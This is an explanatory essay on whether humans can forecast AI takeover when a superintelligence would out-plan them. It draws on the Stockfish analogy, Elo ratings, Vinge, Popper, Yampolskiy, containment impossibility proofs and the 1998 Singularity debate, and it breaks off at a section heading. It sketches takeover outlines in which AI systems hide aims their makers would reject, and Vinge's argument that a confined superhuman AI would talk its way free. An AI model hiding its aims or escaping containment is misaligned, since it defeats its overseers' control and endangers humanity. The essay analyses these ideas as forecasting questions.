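# Can we reason about plausible AI takeover scenarios when a superintelligence would out-plan us?

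## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against humanity's will. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how likely a takeover is. They also disagree about how much anyone can predict about how it would happen, because the systems that worry them most would plan better than the people making the predictions.

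The difficulty usually comes up when a sceptic asks how a superintelligent AI would take over, and a believer replies that nobody can say, any more than an amateur can say how Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will beat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, give this reply on the book's website, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They concede that they could not predict Stockfish's moves without playing at least as well as it does, but they think it is easy to predict that Stockfish would win. They argue that, in the same way, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its particular actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever goal it is pursuing. *The three main doctrines on the future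 of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose members consider the precise course of events after a loss of control unpredictable, but tend to forecast that human civilization would not survive it.

A sceptic who asked how an AI would take over may be dissatisfied with only a prediction of the outcome. Whether that prediction is an adequate reply depends on what kind of claim the original warning was and what the sceptic doubted.

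### Takeover, superintelligence and engines

Takeover requires lasting control, so a cyberattack whose damage engineers repair within a week does not count. The control must also be against the will of humanity, so a handover that people chose and still approve of does not count either. Takeover is also different from extinction. AI systems could hold power permanently while most people went on living, and a war between states armed with AI weapons could kill everyone without any AI system ever being in charge. This distinction matters because much of the literature is about extinction. For example, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which all or almost all humans die. Showing that such events are very hard to bring about would be only weak evidence against takeover.

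*From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) offers an intuitive definition of superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. This is a high bar, because a system that outwits any single expert might still lose to a ministry or large company with thousands of experts.

The argument about prediction requires only a superior planner, meaning an agent that can find better ways to reach its goals in a given domain than the forecaster can. Stockfish, for example, is a superior planner only at chess. Chess players call such programs engines, and Stockfish and Leela are two of the best known.

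The chess comparison also takes the opponent's goal for granted. The rules of chess set both players' goal, so nobody has to ask whether Stockfish is trying to win. What an AI would be trying to do is a large part of the dispute. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that they leave open: how hard it is to align an AI (give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The chess comparison is relevant only to the second. Someone who thinks alignment will turn out to be easy can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about chess and still expect no takeover.

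### Outcome forecasts, outlines and exact paths

An outcome forecast is a claim about where events end, such as who wins, but not about how they get there. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives an example. Its author would bet "my life savings" on AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind revealed in 2017, against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. One can make that bet without any opinion about openings or endgames. Another example comes from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI. It reports that in its own large survey, the median machine learning researcher appeared to put a 5–10% chance on extinction from human-level AI. It classes this figure as evidence that does not point to any specific scenario.

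An outline describes the main stages by which an outcome comes about, but not the particular actions. In chess, an outline might be that the engine wins a pawn in the middlegame, trades off most of the pieces and promotes the extra pawn in the endgame. For a takeover, it might be that people hand more and more important work to AI systems, the systems hide aims their makers would reject, and by the time anyone notices, nobody can switch them off.

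An exact path is the full sequence of particular actions. In chess that is the complete list of moves.

These claims nest. If a game follows a given list of moves, and that list fits the outline, then the outline is true. If the outline is true, the engine has won. Whenever one claim implies another, every way for the more specific claim to come true is also a way for the more general one to come true, so the specific claim cannot be the more probable of the two:

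P(exact path) ≤ P(outline) ≤ P(outcome)

This inequality only ranks the claims by probability and does not show that any of them is likely. Someone who gives takeover one chance in a thousand and someone who gives it nine chances in ten can both accept it. It also holds only where one claim implies the other. An outline that ends in takeover implies takeover, but its opening stage alone, in which people hand important work to AI systems, does not, and may well be far more probable than takeover. Readers can easily conclude that a whole story is likely because its opening is.

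Adding details to a story quickly makes it less likely. Suppose a story depends on ten choices, and each has an 80% chance of going as written, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten go as written is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that each decision in their own book's takeover story may seem plausible in isolation, but that after a fairly small number of such decisions the particular path has become very unlikely.

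That admission is less damaging than it may sound, because the probability that a takeover happens is a different quantity from the probability that it follows a given outline if it happens. The two combine by multiplication:

P(takeover by this outline) = P(takeover) × P(this outline, given takeover)

To use invented numbers, if takeover has a probability of 20%, and a particular outline would account for a tenth of all takeovers, then that outline has a probability of 2%. A critic who shows that the outline has only a 2% chance has not shown the same of takeover, because nine other outlines could also have 2% each, for a total of 20%. This sum works only if the outlines don't overlap, so two stories that differ only in minor details count as one. Conversely, a forecaster might be 90% sure what a takeover would look like and think the chance of one is 1%.

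Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is often more predictable than the pathway because many paths lead to the same destination. Their argument relies on many small chances adding up to a large one, which is possible but not guaranteed. Ten scenarios with a 0.01% chance each add up to only 0.1%. Anyone who claims the total is high needs a reason besides the number of scenarios they can describe.

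### What a scenario is for

Most published takeover scenarios are outlines with invented detail added. They serve different purposes, so a valid criticism of one may not apply to another. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to methods in futures studies, sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to achieve a target set in advance. Writing about takeover includes many scenarios of the first two types. The third type works backward from a target the user wants to reach, and people who warn of takeover don't want it to happen. They also tell stories simply to make an argument easier to picture.

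Some scenarios are offered as *predictions*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI development up to and beyond the point where AI systems surpass humans at every task, and its stated goal is "predictive accuracy." It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues still present their story as one of many possible futures, and they wrote two different endings. They call the task of prediction impossible but worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. They have also explained that, when they published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year, or story, can still be improbable, because it only has to be more likely than each alternative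 taken singly. The proper test of a scenario offered as a prediction is to wait and compare it with events.

*Possibility.* Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a different exercise in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. An improbable scenario would still count, because one sound example disproves a claim of impossibility. Finding no such scenario would establish impossibility only if the team had covered every option, which is hard to do when the imagined opponent is better than they are at finding options. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but possible. Critch and Tsimerman also discuss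 what could happen, offering their scenarios as "possibilities that we can work to avoid" in the hope of building public support for preventive measures.

*Illustration.* The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows a fictional AI named Sable, in a story they say "isn't a prediction". *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the story follows one arbitrarily chosen route among many, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. If they are right about the story's role, refuting one of its details doesn't refute the argument, and the story itself gives readers no evidence for the argument, even if it frightens them.

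*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that proponents like step-by-step scenarios because they force critics to identify which steps they find implausible. This is an advantage when the scenario is a prediction, but an author who offers it only as an illustration may respond to criticism of one step by replacing it with another.

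### Elo ratings

In chess, outcome forecasts come with numbers attached. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. It rises when a player does better than their rating predicted and falls when they do worse. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score. In the form that appears in Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, the formula is:

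expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, so it is positive for the weaker player. Under the rules of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing.

For a player rated 400 points below their opponent, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so the player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 0.09, and the opponent's is 10/11, or about 0.91. At a gap of 800 points, the exponent is 2, and the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, or just under 0.01. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two scores by ten.

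An expected score differs from a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains a 400-point advantage as being ten times more likely to win, but notes that the probability can also be read as an expected score. Where draws are common, only the expected-score reading is reliable. With a 400-point gap, the weaker player's expected one point from eleven games could come from one win and ten losses, or from two draws and nine losses. In Milvang's data from more than seven million tournament games, a player rated 2500 with the white pieces against one rated 2300 wins 69.3% of the time, loses 13.4% and draws 17.3%. White's expected score is therefore about 0.78, a little above the formula's 0.76, because moving first is an advantage.

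FIDE's official table uses a slightly different curve and rounds to two decimals. It gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92 at a gap of 400 points and 1.0 at any gap above 735. Because the 1.0 is rounded, it doesn't rule out the weaker player scoring.

An Elo forecast is an outcome forecast in the strictest sense, because it uses the two players' ratings and nothing about the moves. Someone who has never learned how the knight moves can still make a good one. The accuracy of these forecasts comes from a long record of earlier games, all of which began with the full set of pieces on both sides (in an odds game, the stronger player starts with one or more missing). Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

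### Four positions

Four answers to the sceptic's question recur in the debate.

- Nobody can foresee anything useful about a smarter planner, neither what it will do nor where its actions will lead.
- A weaker forecaster can foresee who wins but not how, which is the Stockfish reply, and which readers of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* will know as Vingean uncertainty.
- A forecaster can credibly describe the main stages of a takeover, though not the particular actions.
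- Takeover stories are either too detailed to be likely or too vague to test, and it is the vagueness that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, hold against Yudkowsky and Soares.

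## The view that a smarter planner cannot be foreseen at all

The most sceptical view is that a weaker forecaster can say nothing useful about a superior planner, not even whether it would win. If so, takeover scenarios are worthless as forecasts, but so are assurances that a superintelligence would be harmless. The Stockfish reply fails too, because it is a forecast of who wins. Someone who could foresee nothing at all would have no more reason to expect a takeover than a golden age, although people usually mention unpredictability as a reason to worry.

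Few people believe that a smarter planner cannot be foreseen at all. The writers best known for this view mostly defend weaker versions of it.

### The opaque wall

The best-known image of this view comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than humans, and that "our old models must be discarded" when it did. He called this event the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had noticed the problem first. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and their most careful extrapolations soon ended in "the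 unknowable".

Part of the difficulty is that an author who wants to show a genius's plan has to think of the plan. Vinge described this in 2001 as a problem writers face whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the remark as an epigraph in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Authors can spend a month on a decision that the character makes in a second, and they can arrange the plot so that the character's guesses turn out to be right. These methods make up for a lack of speed or information, but they don't give authors ideas that are beyond them.

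Vinge's essay similarly distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

In an interview with the science-fiction magazine *Lightspeed*, Vernor Vinge explains why he expects superintelligence to bring more than the usual surprises. Earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them once they happened. Mark Twain, brought to the present, would need a day or two to catch up. Nobody could explain the present to a goldfish, and Vinge thinks a superintelligence would exceed us roughly as we exceed the goldfish. His own novels avoid the problem with what he calls a "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible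 in certain parts of the galaxy. He admires Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* for following events from the 2010s into the 2070s, but says even Stross did not seriously claim that the last part showed what a world with superintelligence would be like.

The experience of novelists is decent evidence that exact paths are hard to foresee, because a novel needs particular actions and conversations. It is much weaker evidence that outcomes are hard to forecast. A novelist can write that the genius won without saying how, and that may still be a good forecast even if it makes a poor story. Vinge makes this kind of forecast himself when he argues that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman AI. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he says, they would surely come up with "helpful advice"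 that happened to set them free. His argument works without specifying the advice. The example covers only weak superhumanity, in which the prisoner is faster but not cleverer, but being cleverer as well would presumably not make escape less likely.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made an older argument that does not depend on superintelligence. He was arguing against historicism, by which he meant the belief that history follows laws that allow scientists to predict its course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how that knowledge will grow.

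The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Popper found nearly self-evident. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", a line quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*. An article in Mises Wire explains the reasoning: if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. For example, someone who had worked out in 1957 exactly what the internet would be and how it would function would have invented it then.

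The argument is easy to apply to takeover. A superior planner may discover things no human knows. If its plan depends on one of those discoveries, nobody can write the plan down today without making the discovery first.

But Popper's contradiction arises only when someone tries to predict the content of a discovery. An investor can predict that batteries will improve without knowing what chemistry will improve them. In the same way, a forecaster could predict that an AI would find some way past a security system without being able to name it. That forecast might be wrong, but it would not be contradictory. Popper's argument also doesn't apply if an AI could gain power using methods that people already understand, because describing those methods doesn't require predicting new knowledge.

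The argument also can't explain why prediction should become impossible at superintelligence in particular. Human knowledge has been growing since the first stone tools, so if its growth made everything unforeseeable, nobody could ever have predicted anything about human affairs. Popper did not claim that, and he allowed for conditional predictions of the kind economists make, about what will happen under given circumstances. His argument supports the weaker claim that the more an account of the future depends on discoveries nobody has made, the less detail anyone can fill in.

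### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tries to settle the matter with a proof. By unpredictability he means that nobody can "precisely and consistently" foretell the particular actions of an intelligent system, even knowing its final goals. He then assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
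3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if its first line covers every decision. Someone who knew every move Stockfish was going to make could play exactly as well as Stockfish, so in that case the second line follows. It doesn't follow if the first line covers only some decisions, since an amateur who sees that Stockfish is about to recapture a queen has predicted one of its decisions and is still an amateur. The proof therefore shows only that a person will get at least one decision wrong, which is consistent with getting 99 in every 100 right.

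Even when the first line covers every decision, the third needs two assumptions that Yampolskiy does not supply. The first is that the domain is one in which being smarter means choosing differently. A bright child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence can do no better, so the child can match it at that game without being as smart. The second is that the forecaster has no tools. Someone can predict Stockfish's next move by running a second copy, provided both search the same fixed number of positions on a single processor thread. The person and the copy together play as well as Stockfish, but the person has learned nothing about chess.

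Yampolskiy concedes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical predictions that are better than random, and that the limit on prediction is most pronounced for superintelligent systems in novel domains. He suggests measuring unpredictability with Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what happens, and offers the rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. If that is even roughly right, a slightly smarter system would be slightly more surprising, and forecasts would get worse gradually rather than suddenly becoming impossible.

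The proof also doesn't rule out predicting results. Knowing who will win a game doesn't enable anyone to play it, so correctly predicting the winner doesn't lead to the proof's second line. In Yampolskiy's own examples, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero did not know which moves their system would choose. They could predict only that it would try to win with whatever actions were available, and he notes that it did win.

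### A procedure for every program

Another impossibility argument comes from the halting problem in the theory of computation, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use his result to prove that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans.

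The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a procedure existed, and call it Harm. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. T is cut off from the outside world and can't do harm itself, so the new program does harm exactly when T finishes. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore tell us whether T finishes on I, for any T and I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

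Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. Guaranteeing that the machine is safe would then mean guaranteeing that every program is safe.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out forecasting. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that Turing's result means only that any given procedure will fail on some programs, not that every program is unpredictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is easy to predict. It compares treating every program as unpredictable to thinking that Pythagoras' theorem has no proof because no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. The CSER researchers also doubt the assumption that a superintelligence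 would run any possible program. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and engineers could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary code. The researchers still expect complex AI systems to be hard to predict in practice.

Another problem with using the theorem in this debate is that it has nothing to do with intelligence. The program that defeats Harm can be extremely stupid, and a superintelligent checker would fail on it just as a human one would. Because the result also holds when the forecaster is smarter, it can't show what is special about forecasting a superior planner.

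The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also requires answers that are never wrong. They accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate as close to zero as one likes, though never all the way, and forecasters rarely hope for that much accuracy. Forecasters also don't need to predict every detail. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to learn the exact state after a thousand steps is to run all thousand. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that such systems can still be predictable at a coarser scale, which ignores individual cells. Whether contests between minds have such a scale is an open question, but the theory of computation doesn't rule it out.

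### The 1998 debate

Vinge's claim got its most thorough examination in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Hanson records the exchange in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*. He thought people were conflating separate claims. Someone could believe that superintelligence was coming, and that progress would then become extremely fast, without believing that the world afterwards was unpredictable. He called Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that we cannot gain knowledge of that world, not just that we have little now. Anyone convinced of it, he argued, would have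 no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not tell what any present action would lead to.

This does not refute the view. It may be true that nobody can steer the outcome, however unwelcome that would be. But Bostrom shows that anyone who holds the view must accept this conclusion, and few people who talk about unpredictability seem willing to. Vinge, for example, maintains in his 1993 essay that humans have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make things happen in less harmful ways. That advice makes sense only if some conditions foreseeably lead to better results than others. Vinge partly acknowledges the difficulty when he compares the situation to setting off an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

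The view may also allow slightly more practical guidance than Bostrom suggests. Someone who thinks that nothing about a superintelligence is foreseeable would have no reason to prefer one design to another, but could still refuse to build any of them out of a dislike of irreversible gambles.

Bostrom's examples, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, challenge this view more directly, because a single well-founded prediction would disprove it. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought economic reasoning would let us predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that we could predict roughly what the world would become by working out which values the superintelligence's creators would have, since the superintelligence would have great power to make the world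 fit those values.

None of these forecasts is secure. The colonization forecast assumes that the superintelligence wants something that space can provide. The forecast from values assumes that the creators pass on their own values. Bostrom said they would unless they made a serious mistake, but people who fear a takeover expect them to make one. He also granted that even if we knew which value would prevail, we might be unable to compute what arrangement of matter would best serve it.

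Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented, set a lower bar for prediction. He argued that an event is predictable to some extent whenever we have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Clinton over Dole. By this standard, Nielsen thought we could at least begin by ruling things out, such as signals that travel faster than light. This is a better counterexample than Bostrom's because it doesn't depend on what the superintelligence wants, although it does depend on there being no unknown law of nature that provides a way around the known ones. But it is of limited use, since we can't infer whether an AI will take over from the fact that it can't send signals faster than light.

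Hanson rejected the goldfish analogy. A goldfish fails to understand people, he argued, because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and a growing science of minds. If the important difference is whether a mind can think abstractly at all, humans share that ability with a superintelligence and might understand it in outline, even if they could never match it. Hanson thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall. He asked Vinge to disavow the word "unknowable", which he said had become a mental block for many people who would otherwise think seriously about the future.

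In his replies, Vinge conceded much of the argument. He restated his position in what he called its "mild form", the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He wrote that he had no "killer argument" on Hanson's point about general cognition. He increasingly found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, with unconscious processes supplying extraordinarily good intuition. He also said that if the transition were slow, speculating about what superhumans would be like would be a matter of life and death. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to arguing about how fast the transition would happen.

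Vinge retreated only partly, saying in the same replies that his intuition still favoured the strong version. On 19 September, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, again compared the coming change to the difference between a chimpanzee or goldfish and a human. Ten years later, in an interview published by Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he described himself as "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, but he never produced the argument he had admitted he lacked.

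The programmer Hal Finney accepted that we might be to a superintelligence as insects are to us, but questioned whether this supports Vinge. Insects don't understand people or anything else, yet Finney thought their simple models of the world often work about as well on humans as on other things. Butterflies keep away from any large animal as a possible threat, which also helps them avoid humans with nets. Fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off human society for a very long time. So we might predict some simple facts about a superintelligence, at the level of detail we can manage, without having any idea what it is thinking.

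Finney is right that failing to understand an agent is different from being unable to predict it, but his sample of insects is biased in his favor. We notice the species that coped with humans and not the ones that lost their habitat. The successful species also got their models through natural selection, so a great many individuals with worse models died first. Humanity would not get thousands of attempts at dealing with a superintelligence. Insects also predict only local, repetitive human behavior. A butterfly can avoid a hand, but it cannot foresee that someone is about to plough up the meadow, and forecasting a takeover is much more like forecasting the ploughing.

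### What remains of the view

Without special tools, no forecaster can reliably predict the exact path of a superior planner in a domain where better planning means making different choices. If a sceptic asks exactly how an AI would take over, nobody could answer even if takeover were certain. The lack of an answer is therefore no evidence against takeover. By the same reasoning, a story that does give an exact path deserves no extra credence for its details.

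Popper's argument also implies that any list of scenarios will always be incomplete. Yampolskiy quotes the website Arbital on "strong cognitive uncontainability", its term for an agent that knows facts we don't and can use them in strategies we wouldn't recognize in advance as successful. Nobody can put such a strategy on a list, so a defence that blocks every known route to takeover could still fail. How worrying that is depends on how many undiscovered strategies exist, which we can't determine from these arguments.

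Vinge's mild claim probably holds too, but it is too vague to be very useful. "Less understandable" could mean that forecasts about a superintelligence will be slightly worse than forecasts about a foreign government, or barely better than guessing.

Unpredictable actions don't imply unpredictable results. Yudkowsky, for one, accepts that a smarter planner's actions are unpredictable but holds that their results are predictable. Nothing in Popper, Yampolskiy or the theory of computation rules that out, though a forecast of the results could still be wrong.

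## The view that the winner can be foreseen but not the method

Yudkowsky set out this position in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, which starts with a puzzle about what it means to believe that someone is good at chess. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not in the running for the title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move in a given position, he would pick whatever looked best to him, whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change his guesses, so it may seem to have no content.

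Yudkowsky answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, not a draw or a win for Mr. G. A vast number of final positions would fit that prediction, but a vast number would also prove it wrong. The more probability he puts on a win for Kasparov, the better he thinks Kasparov is.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction, he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. Most forecasting methods, by contrast, give the steps along the way as well as the outcome. If a coin starts on heads and someone turns it over every minute, the rule that gives heads after a hundred minutes also gives the coin's face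 at every minute in between.

The passenger does need to know something about the driver. Yudkowsky names three conditions:

- **Goal.** The friend wants the passenger to catch the flight.
- **Competence.** The friend plans well enough to get to the airport.
- **Fit.** The friend knows enough about this particular city. The passenger doesn't need to know any of its streets.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar way of predicting chess computers decades earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He noted that the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the code. An opponent could instead assume that the machine was trying to win and would choose well, then work out the best move and expect that one. Dennett warned that this fails when the forecaster is worse than the computer at finding the best move. Yudkowsky's forecaster is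 in that position, but uses Dennett's assumptions about the machine's goal and skill to predict the result instead of the move.

### The same guesses, a different result

Someone can be confident about the result of a game while being unsure about the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. Another, imaginary player, RandomBlue, chooses each move by a lottery with exactly those probabilities. The human assigns the same probabilities to the next move whichever of the two is playing, but should expect to do much better against RandomBlue.

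RandomBlue does worse because its risk of making a losing move accumulates over the game. Suppose the human's probabilities give it a 5% chance on each turn of playing a move that looks reasonable but loses. Over 40 turns, its chance of avoiding every such move is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Deep Blue recognizes and avoids most of these moves. The human can't identify them but can still know that Deep Blue is better at spotting them.

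The human should also react differently to surprising moves from the two opponents. If Deep Blue plays a move that the human thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength the human missed, and the human's prospects are worse than they seemed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably a bad move, and the human's prospects have improved. Yudkowsky contrasts the creative unpredictability of intelligence with the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator", in a line that Yampolskiy (2019) uses as an epigraph.

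Arbital calls the forecaster's state of mind when facing Deep Blue "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent becomes more capable, the forecaster becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their result. The claim about actions is Vinge's principle, which Arbital restricts to domains too complicated for perfect play. Deep Blue's programmers could not build a superhuman player and still foresee all its moves unaided, because anyone who could do that could play as well as Deep Blue.

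Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument with Stockfish 17 in place of Deep Blue, and a footnote on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why one can't derive the result from guesses about the moves. The rules of chess determine everything that can follow from a position, but no player, including Stockfish, can work out all of it. A stronger player knows more of these consequences. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, its opponent learns that they overlooked something in the position, even though they knew all the rules.

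This way of reading surprises is only as reliable as the evidence that the opponent is strong. Thousands of games justify it for Stockfish. With an unfamiliar player, the forecaster has to allow that a strange move might be either a deep plan or a blunder. Someone already convinced that an AI system is a brilliant strategist could take each of its apparent mistakes as proof of a hidden plan, and then no behaviour could count against the belief.

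### One in a trillion and 99 in 100

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two forecasts can be. Suppose an engine makes 40 moves in a game, and its human opponent has a 50% chance of guessing each one, given that all the earlier guesses were right. The chance of guessing the whole sequence is:

0.5^40 ≈ 9 × 10^−13

That is about one in a trillion. But an engine rated 800 points above the human has an expected score of about 0.99.

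The 50% figure is invented, and real players vary in how well they guess, but the contrast doesn't depend on it. Even with a 90% chance of guessing each move, the human would foresee the whole sequence only about 1.5% of the time. The two forecasts don't conflict, because the guessed sequence is only one of an enormous number of games the engine could win.

A gap of 800 points between a grandmaster and a top chess engine is realistic. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives Stockfish 14 an estimated rating of 3549, 800 points above a grandmaster rated about 2750. The same essay lists Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853, so the Elo formula would give him an expected score of just under 0.02 points per game.

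But titotal warns that these estimates are crude when the difference in skill is very large. The formula gives titotal a one in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but titotal thinks the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. Once a forecast based on skill is nearly certain, most of the remaining risk of error comes from things it leaves out, such as a drunk champion or a computer that crashes. A forecaster who is 99.99% sure of the winner needs to have considered those too.

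### A proof that names the winner

Mathematicians can prove who should win the board game Hex without knowing a winning strategy. Two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons. Red tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left edge to the right. When the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so the game can't end in a draw.

The mathematician John Nash found that the first player can always win. His proof, which *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out in detail, has become known as strategy-stealing:

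1. In a game like Hex, either one of the players can force a win or both can force a draw. Hex has no draws, so one of the players can force a win.
2. Suppose it is the second player, who has some winning strategy.
3. The first player can then claim any cell at random, pretend that this move never happened, and follow the second player's strategy. If the strategy ever calls for the cell already claimed, the first player claims another random cell and carries on.
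4. An extra cell never hurts the player who holds it, so the first player wins.
5. Both players can't win the same game, so the supposition in step 2 is false. It must be the first player who can force a win.

The proof doesn't show where the first player should begin. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, ask whether such arguments can be made to yield a winning move. They point out that this is plainly hard in some constructed games, such as one where the first player chooses which side to play in a difficult game without draws. The first player can certainly win, because one of the two sides has a winning strategy, but choosing the right side means solving the original game.

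That example is artificial, so they also studied a natural class of games that includes Hex. They proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard for the class as a whole, even in games that can't be drawn. A fast general method for finding the move could therefore be used to quickly solve every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Some games in the class are still easy. In one, all the first moves are equivalent by symmetry, so if the first player can win, any first move is a winning one.

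Hex is therefore a counterexample to one objection to the Stockfish reply, that nobody can know who will win without knowing how. It doesn't show much more than that, because Nash's theorem is about perfect play and doesn't predict what any particular player will do. A beginner who moves first against an expert has a winning strategy at the start of the game, but will probably still lose.

The forecast about Kasparov, by contrast, concerns a particular player who makes mistakes, and it is based on evidence about his skill. Engines aren't perfect either. In the comments on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, one reader describes composed chess problems a couple of hundred moves deep that humans can solve because every move is forced, while engines struggle because there are too many branches to search. Stockfish can be bad at these problems and still beat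 everyone, since such positions rarely come up in games.

A takeover forecast is the same kind of claim as the one about Kasparov. Nobody has proved that a winning strategy against humanity exists. Nash's proof could not be adapted to show it, because it requires the two sides to be in symmetric positions, and an AI system and humanity would start with very different resources.

### Pinballs, magnets and melting ice

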